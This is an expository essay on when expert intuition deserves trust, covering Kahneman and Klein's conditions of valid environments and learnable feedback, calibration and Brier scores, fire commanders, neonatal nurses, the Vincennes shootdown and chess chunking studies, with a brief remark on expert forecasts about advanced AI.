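# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether judgments about advanced AI meet the conditions

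## What expert intuition is and the two conditions for trusting it

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the cues or steps that produced it. Physicians, firefighters, traders and managers all rely on such judgments. Some professionals make very good intuitive judgments, while others who are equally experienced do worse than a simple formula. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave the best-known explanation of this difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Although they had built their careers on opposite views of experts, they agreed that skill depends on the environment a person works in and on the person's opportunity to learn that environment.

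Kahneman tells two stories about people acting on intuition in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the first, a team of firefighters was hosing down a kitchen fire when the commander heard himself shout an order to get out, without knowing why. The floor collapsed almost as soon as they had left. The heart of the fire was in the basement beneath them, and the commander realized only afterwards that the fire had been unusually quiet and his ears unusually hot. In the second, the chief investment officer of a large financial firm had just put tens of millions of dollars into Ford stock because the cars at an automobile show had impressed him and he trusted his gut feeling.

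The commander's intuition deserves more trust than the investor's because it responded to evidence about what he was judging. A large fire under the floor makes a room hotter than a small kitchen fire would, so the heat was evidence of the larger fire. The investor liked Ford's cars, but good cars are not evidence that a share is cheap. Anyone could see the cars, and whatever they revealed about Ford's prospects was presumably in the price already. Kahneman's diagnosis is that the investor answered an easy question (do I like these cars?) in place of a hard one (is this stock underpriced?) without noticing the switch. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two men, since both acted without hesitation. The outcomes don't either, because one narrow escape proves little and Ford shares may well have gone up.

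In 1992 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess masters, defined skilled intuition in a way that Kahneman and Klein both accept. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon therefore called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child who sees an animal and calls it a dog is doing the same thing and, like the expert, can't explain how. The grandmaster Vincent Keymer describes intuition in nearly Simon's terms in a newspaper interview quoted by Raab and colleagues (2026), saying that as soon as he sees a position he knows, he has a feeling for what to do.

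Simon's definition makes expert intuition less mysterious, and it also limits what intuition can do, because memory can return only what experience has put there. But Simon was defining skilled intuition. The investor's enthusiasm for Ford also came unbidden, but it lacked the experience that would make it recognition. Part of the long quarrel over intuition comes from using the word for both kinds of judgment. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) points out that his colleagues use it only for judgments built on experience, while their opponents use it for a source of bias and error.

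### Two schools and two standards

Klein's school, naturalistic decision making, studies how skilled people make decisions in their real work. Research on chess masters inspired it, and its first big finding came from fire commanders. In the 1980s, Klein and two colleagues found that the commanders mostly considered only one option before acting, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognized the kind of fire they were facing, considered the first action that came to mind, imagined carrying it out and, if it seemed to work, gave the order. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

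According to Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008), the field's founders were frustrated with earlier decision research. It had shown that people do not list their options, attach probabilities and values to each and pick the best total, but it had not shown what people do instead. Practitioners found the training and tools based on these formal methods cumbersome and did not adopt them. A US Army research institute began to fund several of the naturalistic researchers in the mid-1980s. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, which prompted the Navy's interest in the research. The field dates from a meeting in 1989, where some thirty researchers compared their work on firefighters, military officers, nuclear plant controllers and others.

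Researchers in the heuristics and biases tradition, which Kahneman founded with Amos Tversky, study systematic errors in intuitive judgment, mostly through experiments. Their skepticism goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reported in 1954 that simple statistical models had beaten clinicians in almost every comparison he could find. Kahneman read Meehl's book a year later, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each interview, he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain about them. He named this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence that a judgment's record of accuracy does not justify.

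Tversky and Kahneman began in 1969 by asking a group of methodologists and statisticians, including textbook authors, how large a sample a study needed. Even these experts gave poor intuitive answers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) presented the theory that people judge probabilities by rules of thumb, such as resemblance to a stereotype or how easily examples come to mind, and that these rules usually work but fail in predictable ways.

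One of their questions describes Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and asks whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Answering "librarian" because Steve sounds like one overlooks the base rate, which is how common each possibility is before considering the particular case. The United States has more than twenty male farmers for every male librarian. Even if the description fitted librarians ten times as well as farmers, the odds would still be more than two to one that Steve is a farmer.

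The schools also judged experts by different standards, which explains much of their disagreement. Fire departments don't rank their commanders, so researchers in Klein's tradition use reputation backed by results to identify the best peers, and treat them as the standard. If colleagues say that a fire would not have spread so far with X in charge, X counts as an expert. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare professionals with the best formula. The formula combines a few variables with fixed weights, using information the professional also had, and the researchers test which of the two predicts new cases better. A clinician can easily pass the first test and fail the second by predicting better than novices but worse than the formula, so both schools could describe the same person accurately and still reach opposite opinions of expertise.

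Neither standard works everywhere. Every profession has its most respected members, even one in which nobody can do the task, so reputation cannot establish that a profession's members have any skill. Klein himself concedes that many self-proclaimed experts convince others but perform no better than chance. A formula needs a measurable outcome, a stock of similar cases and stable conditions, and a burning building offers little of that.

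### The two conditions

Kahneman invited Klein to work out with him what separates good intuition from bad. He had tried such "adversarial collaborations" before, as an alternative to what he called angry science, where opponents exchange hostile critiques and nobody concedes anything. Klein writes in *Conversations With Kahneman* (2024) that their joint work began in 2004. Their argument starts from Simon's definition of intuition.

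If skilled intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognize, so the environment needs enough validity. Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to mean that cues someone could in principle identify have a stable relationship to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. The cues must exist, but the expert need not be able to name them. Buildings about to collapse very probably give early signs. There is very probably no public information that predicts a rise in a particular stock, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Validity is a property of the task, so neither talent nor long experience can make up for its absence.

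Recognition also depends on memories of earlier cases, so the second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues. That means prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback about how one's judgments turned out. A fire commander who sends water into a room sees within minutes how the fire changes. Someone who hires executives may wait years to learn how they performed, never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done, and can always explain away the ones who failed. In environments that the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked, the feedback is misleading, and practice can then teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein conclude that without an opportunity to learn, an intuition can be correct only by luck.

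Summaries list either two or three conditions, but the content is the same. Klein counted two in a joint interview with the business journal McKinsey Quarterly. Kahneman later counted three, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Daniel Kahneman* (2018), by listing practice and immediate feedback separately.

Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The 10,000-hour figure is an estimate for chess masters, and Kahneman and Klein add that people can acquire most skills with less. *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground* (2015) challenges their favorite example, fire commanders, because the most experienced commander in Warsaw had only 1,256 hours of command in total, with feedback of middling quality. The concern is fair, but the objection assumes that skilled intuition takes tens of thousands of hours, which Kahneman and Klein do not claim. Hours in command also leave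 out what a commander learned at fires run by others and from years of discussing fires with colleagues.

An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. Poker is an example, because some bets are reliably better than others and players can learn which. A player who bets only with a 60 percent chance of winning will still lose two bets in five on average, so a single result, good or bad, does not show whether an expert's judgment is sound. Kahneman and Klein also class warfare as a high-validity environment. War may well have regularities, but an officer sees far fewer battles than a card player sees hands, and regularities do not make intuition trustworthy unless the expert has had enough chance to learn them.

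At the other extreme, they describe two cases with almost no validity, the future value of individual stocks and long-term political events. For stocks, they rely on the argument about prices. For politics, they cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They also argue that if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways no one could have predicted. They conclude that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible".

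This is the weakest step in the argument. Experts may fail because no cues exist or because none of them have found the cues that do, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. It is also circular to infer low validity from experts' poor results and then use low validity to explain those results. The conditions are useful only where there are other grounds for judging validity, as there are for heat coming through a floor. Kahneman and Klein partly acknowledge this difficulty, noting that the validity of an environment is not always easy to determine and that Tetlock's result was not obvious before he had it.

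People can have quick intuitions even about things they have no skill in judging. When people are told that Julie, a graduating senior, read fluently at the age of four and are asked for her grade point average, a number comes to mind at once. The number is about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related, and nothing in the experience shows that it is a guess. For this reason Kahneman and Klein put little weight on how sure an expert feels. Confidence often depends more on how coherent a story is than on how good the evidence for it is, and thin, repetitive evidence can make a very coherent story. They advise looking at the environment in which the expert made the judgment and at the expert's history of learning that environment.

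Whether intuition can be trusted may differ between tasks within a single job. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for professionals having real skill at some of their tasks and little or none at others, which they believe is the norm. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much less good at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its stock is underpriced, which is roughly the Ford investor's situation. Kahneman thinks this is one source of the illusion of validity. Professionals get ample feedback on their short-term judgments and become confident for good reason, then carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, on which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

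Fractionation makes it risky to apply the conditions to whole professions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on using experts to evaluate AI systems, lists intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the fields in which important tasks may meet the conditions. In a 1992 comparison of professions, James Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among those who perform poorly. The two lists need not conflict, because an intelligence analyst may do tasks as different as reading an aerial photograph and predicting a coup.

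### What the authors still disputed

Kahneman pushed for the paper's subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree". Klein calls it "somewhat misleading", because the two disagreed all the time. Kahneman similarly said in his 2022 lecture on joint projects between opponents, *Adversarial Collaboration*, that they had settled the boundaries of trustworthy intuition but still "did not really agree". Part of the disagreement was a matter of taste. Klein delighted in stories of bureaucratic rules that lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman in stories of smug experts who fail embarrassingly. On Edge, a website for essays by scientists, Kahneman described Klein as "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition" and added that Klein disliked even the word "bias".

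Kahneman and Klein also differed on practical questions. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman was warier than Klein of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so. Klein held that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are far from hopeless, so an executive's hunch still carries some information. Kahneman worried that the executive may never think of whole aspects of such a decision, such as what a rival is already developing. He wanted to postpone intuition until the relevant information had been gathered, and he thought checklists most useful where validity is low. Klein wanted pilots to use a checklist before takeoff but doubted that checklists help in ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to judge whether a rule's condition is met. Neither recommended simply obeying a gut feeling, though Kahneman made an exception for decisions under time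 pressure. Klein would treat the feeling as a data point and then test it deliberately.

Kahneman and Klein differ most over fields that are less predictable than firefighting but more predictable than the stock market. The 2009 paper is least helpful for these cases because it gives no scale for measuring validity and no threshold above which intuition becomes trustworthy. Two people who accept both conditions can therefore still disagree about whether to trust intuition about a merger.

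Klein has also continued to criticize the other school. In his 2015 article, he objects that its researchers study mainly naive participants, set out to debunk experts, and count errors while ignoring insights. But he agrees that their view holds best where the environment is chaotic or people have little chance to learn from feedback, which is the same distinction the joint paper made.

The paper synthesizes other people's findings and reports no new test. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge this, and credit Shanteau and Hogarth, among others, with anticipating many of the conclusions. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, trace the requirement of immediate and accurate feedback to work published in 1978 and 1980. Kahneman and Klein's agreement on how to read the literature carries some weight because they were opponents, and each had good reason to look for flaws in the other's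 reading. But their agreement adds no data, so the two conditions are only as well supported as the studies behind them.

### Keeping score

Testing a judge's skill requires a record of their judgments, which is easiest to score when the judgments are probabilities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about three in four of the events they call 75 percent likely should occur. The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 75 percent scores 0.25² = 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.75² = 0.5625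 if it does not.

In a worked example by Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster makes 64 predictions:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The forecaster's calibration is good in the middle of the range and worse at the ends, where a quarter of the "impossible" events happened. The Brier score is 0.199. Thirty of the 64 events (47 percent) happened, so a person who knew only this base rate and answered 47 percent every time would score 0.249. The forecaster's knowledge of the individual cases therefore improved the score by about 0.05.

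The person who always answers 47 percent is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another, so calibration alone is not skill. When the cues carry no information, a judge can beat the base-rate score only by luck, and misplaced confidence makes the score worse. A judge who followed worthless hunches, saying 0 percent half the time and 100 percent the other half, would score about 0.5, which is twice as bad as always answering 47 percent.

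Many beliefs about advanced AI, such as when it will outperform humans at most work or whether it will stay under human control, rest on the judgment of experts who have had little or no feedback on such questions. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, the respondents have no known special skill at forecasting in general but are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

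## Field studies of firefighters, soldiers and nurses

Much of the evidence for skilled intuition comes from interviews about past emergencies. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes researchers riding along on fire calls to watch experts at work, but serious fires were too rare to justify the expense of keeping observers on call. An observer also can't see what a commander notices or expects. The researchers therefore relied on asking commanders to go back through fires they remembered, and they developed this procedure into what is now called the critical decision method.

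An interview takes about two hours and usually covers a single incident that tested the expert's skill, since people remember unusual events better than routine ones. The expert first tells the whole story. The interviewer then puts the events on a timeline and, for each point where the expert could have acted differently, asks what they saw, knew and wanted to achieve, and what else they considered. The interviewers avoided simply asking commanders why they had acted, because that question can lead people to speculate about their motives.

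These questions can bring out knowledge that manuals leave vague. A manual may tell a commander to make sure the water is hitting the seat of the fire. One commander at a burning plastics factory knew that if the water was hitting the seat, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning deeper inside.

### The fire commanders

At the start of Klein's first interview with a fire chief, the chief said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol, according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by Klein's own company, ShadowBox Training. Other commanders described their work in much the same way.

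Klein and colleagues carried out the study in 1985 and first reported it in 1986. They interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years in firefighting and a minimum of 12. The officers described 32 incidents, counting one enormous oil fire as three, and most had happened within the previous year. Their hypothesis that commanders would compare only two options had seemed radical to them, but it turned out to be too conservative. They counted 156 decision points, meaning moments at which more than one action was possible, and sorted them by how the commander had chosen:

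| How the commander chose | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the situation and took the action it suggested | 127 | 81% |
| Compared options | 18 | 12% |
| Worked out a new option | 11 | 7% |

Commanders made 78 percent of these decisions in under a minute. They recalled a particular earlier fire in only three cases. In one, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered that another billboard had collapsed, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, memories of hundreds of similar fires seemed to have merged into a general sense of how such fires behave. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from the oil fire, which was unlike anything the local crews had fought.

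The 81 percent figure depends on what the researchers counted as a decision. Commanders usually could not name an alternative to what they had done. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have tried, or suggested something themselves, and counted the moment as a decision point if they could find at least two options. The more far-fetched alternatives they accepted, the more decisions they would count in which the commander had considered only one option. Still, they had asked for demanding incidents, where one would expect commanders to hesitate between options if they ever did.

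### The model in one rescue

One of the two rescues in the study shows each stage of the recognition-primed decision model. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, and two firefighters had climbed out to hold her arms and legs.

The commander first recognized the kind of situation he faced. In the model, recognition gives a commander a goal, the cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual action. Here the goal was to give the woman firm support, and the usual action was to strap her into a rescue harness.

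He then tested that action by imagining it, which the researchers call mental simulation. The harness fastens from the front, and the woman was face down. Turning her over would endanger both her and his crew, and fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He rejected it and considered the next standard device, a rescue strap, which had the same drawbacks. He couldn't think of a different way to use the strap that was simple enough to talk his crew through. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. It could go on from behind and had only one buckle, so he told his crew to use it.

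He had considered four options in less than a minute, one after another, without comparing any two. He stopped at the first one that seemed good enough, a strategy that Herbert Simon called satisficing. Its great advantage in an emergency is that the commander nearly always has an action ready.

The rescue almost failed because ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through hers. She fell into the arms of another crew, who had raised a ladder from the road below. The commander realized afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope, but ropes had gone out of favor as rescue tools and he hadn't thought of using one. By mentally simulating the rescue, he had found the flaws in the harness and the strap but not the one in the belt. He had also stopped at the first option that seemed workable, so he never got as far as considering a rope.

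A commander can discover that he has recognized a situation wrongly when events don't match his expectations. The basement fire that Kahneman retells in his book comes from this study. The commander had sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire, backed off and sprayed again, without the effect he expected. He credited a "sixth sense" for his order to leave. Klein and colleagues inferred that he was alarmed because the fire was hotter, quieter and less affected by water than a fire that size should have been. This explanation is plausible, but the commander did not give it himself. The researchers found only three decisions in which such a mismatch made a commander reassess the situation.

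### The neonatal nurses

Nurses in neonatal intensive care look for much fainter signs than a fire commander, who can see the fire respond to water. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study in which Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it, but going back through particular cases with the researchers revealed a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so experience with adult patients could have misled a nurse. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and used these findings to build a training program.

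For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that mainly affects babies of low birth weight and kills 20 to 40 percent of those who develop it. Textbooks listed its signs without separating early ones from late ones. The early signs are also ambiguous, because nearly all of them are likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay.

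The nurses dealt with this by looking for combinations. A swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool made an experienced nurse start to suspect the disease. She then looked for signs of infection, such as a change in color or activity, more frequent pauses in breathing, or simply the "look of the baby". If she found both kinds of sign, she usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge so that they could stop feeding the baby. A hard or discolored abdomen meant the baby needed attention at once. This fits Simon's account of intuition as recognition, since the nurse recognizes a pattern whose parts mean little by themselves.

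Militello was surprised to find few differences in how more and less experienced nurses assessed babies. Fourteen of the nurses had worked in intensive care for ten years on average, and their managers had nominated them as experts. The other five averaged two years. Militello suggested that two years might be enough to learn the skill. That may be right, but five nurses are too few to settle it. Interviews may also bring out what every competent nurse knows and miss what makes the best ones better.

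### Soldiers and the USS Vincennes

The US Army paid for the firefighter study because its own commanders must make fast decisions with lives at stake. The researchers then did follow-up work with staff officers training in battle management at Fort Leavenworth. Kahneman and Klein list military command among the fields in which later studies replicated the model, along with system design and the management of offshore oil installations. These replications make it less likely that one-option decisions are peculiar to firefighting. But they concern how officers decide, not how well, and an officer can recognize a situation quickly and still be wrong. Klein also says the research was used to revise military doctrine, which shows that it persuaded the armed forces but not that the model is correct.

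The USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner in July 1988, was one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy. All 290 people on board the airliner died. Some of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending toward them when their own data showed it climbing. In the model's terms, they went wrong at the first stage, when they mistook the aircraft for an attacker. After that, firing was the obvious action, and better reasoning about the options would not have helped much.

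The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe its work on a decision aid for air defense in coastal waters that would present information to suit the way officers actually decide. Klein and colleagues had already predicted that under time pressure people would either ignore an aid that offered them options or do worse with it, and that an aid that clarified the situation would help. The Navy's designers likewise built displays to help a captain understand what was happening as well as choose a response.

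### Memory, reputation and missing failures

Interviews about past incidents depend on people knowing how they made a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported experiments in which people were often unaware of what had influenced their responses. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked experienced people to recall what they saw, heard and thought at a particular moment, which is different from asking students to explain their behavior in an unfamiliar laboratory. They also had a good answer to the suspicion that commanders told interviewers what they wanted to hear. The interviewers looked first for deliberate comparisons and asked about other strategies only when they found none, so commanders who wanted to please them would have reported more comparisons.

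This reply deals with politeness better than with forgetting. A commander may reject an option in half a second and not remember it an hour later, let alone a year later. The coding was also informal. Colleagues criticized one another's analyses, but nobody measured whether two people working separately would classify the same decision the same way. Klein and colleagues acknowledged the method's limits and presented their interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

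Some fire departments picked the officers whom the researchers could interview, and the sample included no novices. The study therefore can't show how much the commanders' experience helped, or whether a newcomer would also consider only one option but choose a worse one. Peer judgment is a reasonable way to find people worth interviewing, but it can't replace a comparison with novices.

The studies' main limitation as evidence about when to trust intuition is their incomplete record of failures. Klein and colleagues set out to study how commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, although they did find some errors. Nurses may be more likely to recount correct hunches than false alarms, because correct hunches make better stories. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 babies develop an infection and a nurse spots 40 of them early. If she also suspected 40 healthy babies, half of her alarms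 were right. If she suspected 400 healthy babies, only one in eleven was right. Interviews about the 40 successes would sound the same in both cases.

Militello partly addressed this objection. After each nurse had described a correct hunch, the interviewer asked for one that proved wrong and for a case in which the nurse had missed the early signs. But the analysis grouped cues by how worried the nurse was, and did not compare babies who had the disease with those who did not. It therefore shows what makes nurses worry. Measuring how well those worries predict the disease would require recording each suspicion when it arises and checking it against the later diagnosis.

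Defenders of the method can reasonably answer that researchers have to identify a cue before they can test it. That is a strong reason to interview nurses, but it doesn't show how often their hunches are right.

### Cameras on the fire ground

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) reduced the dependence on memory by using helmet cameras to record British commanders at 33 real incidents. They coded the footage by whether the commander was assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. After assessing the situation, commanders were significantly more likely to go straight to action than to form a plan, even at the start of an incident, when one would most expect planning.

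This agrees with what American commanders had told Klein decades earlier. But a camera records only what commanders say and do, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue* that commanders who seemed to have no plan may have been planning silently.

They also tested whether training could change this pattern. Half of a group of experienced commanders received an hour of standard training. The others spent the hour learning to ask themselves three questions before acting: why they were doing this, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks. Forty-six commanders completed virtual-reality emergencies. Those with standard training mostly went straight from assessment to action, while those who had learned the questions more often stated a plan first. The commanders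 who had learned the questions responded to unexpected events in 4.5 seconds on average, against 5.7 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten commanders on a real training ground showed a similar shift toward planning. Moving directly to action therefore seems to be partly a habit, which an hour of training can alter without obviously slowing commanders down. The experimenters did not measure whether the commanders made better decisions.

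Camera footage also shows that a commander's orders may only loosely determine the result. Groenendaal and Helsloot (2016), in *A Preliminary Examination of Command and Control by Incident Commanders*, studied recordings from 55 real incidents in the Netherlands and found that commanders could influence their front-line crews' work but generally did not control it. If so, commanders get less clear feedback than the speed of a fire would suggest, because the crew's performance can make a poor order turn out well or a good one turn out badly.

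Simulations let researchers compare a commander's choice with a standard set in advance. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, gave 43 British commanders two simulated emergencies. In one, children had fallen down a sinkhole, and national guidance allowed commanders to depart from standard procedure to save them. In the other, a contained fire in a high-rise apartment put nobody in immediate danger, and the standard procedure was appropriate. Only 10 commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, while 23 did so at the apartment fire, for instance by sending in one crew without a second to protect its escape route. The commanders had served an average of almost 23 years, about as long as those in Klein's study. An experienced commander may have good reason to ignore official guidance, which can be wrong, but two experienced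 former commanders had designed the apartment fire so that nothing about it called for the extra risk.

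## Chess experiments on pattern recognition

Chess lets researchers compare experts with novices and measure independently whether a decision was good. The studies of fire commanders had no novices and seldom had such a measure. Chess federations calculate a player's Elo rating from results against other rated players, and someone with a 400-point advantage should score about ten points in every eleven games. Kahneman and Klein mention these ratings as a rare standardized measure of expertise. Every game ends in a definite result, and computer programs that play above grandmaster level can now score each move. Experimenters can also show a master and a beginner the same position, or rearrange the pieces to find out what the master's skill depends on.

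In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which players thought aloud while choosing a move. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. The masters considered better moves. Weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad moves and often never considered the best one. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

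De Groot's result suggests that something important happens before masters start calculating. It does not mean that they barely calculate, since later experimenters found that strong players search extensively when a position is complex and they have time.

De Groot also tested his players' memory. He showed them a position from an unfamiliar master game for five seconds or less, then asked them to set it up again. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of about 25 pieces on the right squares. Players below master level did much worse.

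### Real and scrambled boards

One possible explanation is that people with exceptional memories become chess masters. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested this by using scrambled positions as well as real ones. They took positions from published games and made the scrambled versions by moving the pieces to random squares. A master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The middle-game positions had 24 to 26 pieces, of which the players placed roughly this many correctly at the first attempt (the figures for scrambled boards are readings from a graph):

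| Player | Real positions | Scrambled positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Class A player | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

On the scrambled boards, the master lost his lead completely, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. If an exceptional general memory had explained his score on real positions, he should have kept his lead on the scrambled ones.

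The master also fell well short of de Groot's masters. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was the cause, because some came from games between weaker players and several were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master had complained that some looked "unreasonable". When they tried nine new positions from master games, his score rose from 62 to 81 percent. He recognized four of the nine within a second but recalled them hardly better than the other five, so he wasn't relying on memories of particular games.

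### Chunks and the estimate of 50,000

Chase and Simon explained the master's recall in terms of "chunks", familiar patterns in long-term memory that a person can recognize as single units. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but each item can stand for a whole chunk. A master with room for about five chunks could therefore remember 20 or more pieces if each chunk contained four or five. Similarly, a reader who glances at a short sentence can repeat all its letters, but couldn't do so if the same letters were in random order.

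Chase and Simon timed how players placed pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a separate task, the players copied a position that stayed in view. After a single glance at it, they usually placed successive pieces within two seconds of one another. Chase and Simon therefore treated a longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand on adjacent squares or share a color and type. Pieces separated by a longer pause had these relations about as often as pieces picked at random. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, or other clusters of same-colored pieces.

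One result did not fit the theory. If short-term memory has a fixed capacity, a master should recall larger chunks than a weaker player, though not more of them. But the master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks from each middle-game position, while the Class A player recalled 5.7 and the beginner 5.3.

Kahneman and Klein credit Chase and Simon with the estimate that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) traces the estimate to a computer program that Simon and Gilmartin described in 1973. The program recognized stored patterns on a board, kept labels for them in a small short-term memory and reproduced the percentage of pieces that a Class A player recalled. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from these simulations that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, a range that later writers often shortened to 50,000.

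Nobody has counted the patterns in a master's memory, and estimates vary so widely that we can conclude little from the popular figure except that the number is large. The psychologist Dennis Holding doubted even that. He argued that 2,500 patterns could be enough if a chunk records the pieces' positions relative to one another but not their location on the board, since one chunk could then apply in many places. Gobet and Simon tested this idea by showing players mirror images of real positions. Recall got worse even though the relations among the pieces were intact, so players apparently store patterns together with their locations. This is evidence against Holding's low figure, but it doesn't establish the higher one.

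### Random boards again, and templates

The 1973 experiment had only three players, and its one master was out of practice. Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer with 26 players. Masters recalled 92 percent of the pieces from real positions, experts (the level just below) 57 percent and Class A players 32 percent. From scrambled positions, they recalled 19, 14 and 12 percent.

The main finding therefore held up, but the masters kept a slight lead on the scrambled boards. The lead was not statistically significant in this experiment, and most single experiments are too small to detect a lead that slight. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) covers 13 experiments, and the strongest group beat the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. An extra 400 rating points was associated with recalling about one more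 piece on a scrambled board and about five more on a real one.

Chunks can explain this small advantage. Even randomly placed pieces form a few familiar patterns, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them. Guessing is a less likely explanation, because the masters in Gobet and Simon's own experiments did not put significantly more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did.

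*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found a similar advantage in other fields, including music and computer programming. Experts remembered random material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. The advantage suggests that experts remember more than the overall meaning of a scene, since random material has none. Its modest size suggests that they don't simply have better memories in general, which would help them as much with random material as with meaningful material.

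Gobet and Simon's 1998 experiment also suggested that masters store larger chunks than Chase and Simon had found in 1973. Chase and Simon's players could pick up several pieces at once, so the number of pieces a hand could hold may have limited how large a chunk appeared to be. Gobet and Simon's players had to place each piece separately with a mouse. After subtracting the time spent moving the mouse, Gobet and Simon found that the masters' largest chunk in a real position averaged nearly 17 pieces. The largest in 1973 had been seven. Masters and Class A players differed by less than one in the number of chunks they recalled, which is much closer to the original theory's prediction than the 1973 result was.

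Gobet and Simon call these large patterns templates. A template has a stable core, such as the typical arrangement of pieces in a familiar opening, and slots for the details of a particular position. Players build templates slowly through practice, but can then fill the slots within seconds. This explains the puzzling earlier finding that giving players another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it did little harm to their recall. The task should have wiped out anything in short-term memory, but players had already stored the details in the template's slots in long-term memory.

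Templates are also linked to plans and typical moves, so a player who recognizes the type of position has some idea of what to do, much like the fire commander in Klein's model.

### How much depends on looking ahead

In 1982, Holding and Reynolds gave players partly randomized positions. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker players did, but were still better at searching for the best move. Holding concluded that recognition can't explain chess skill.

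Gobet and Simon reply that players also recognize patterns in positions they only imagine. A pattern on the board suggests a move, the player imagines making it, and the imagined position contains new patterns that suggest further moves. This is a good answer to Holding, and Chase and Simon had already proposed it. But it makes memory for the starting position a poor test of the theory, because much of the recognition would happen later. This process resembles the fire commander's mental simulation, which Kahneman and Klein compare to what de Groot called progressive deepening.

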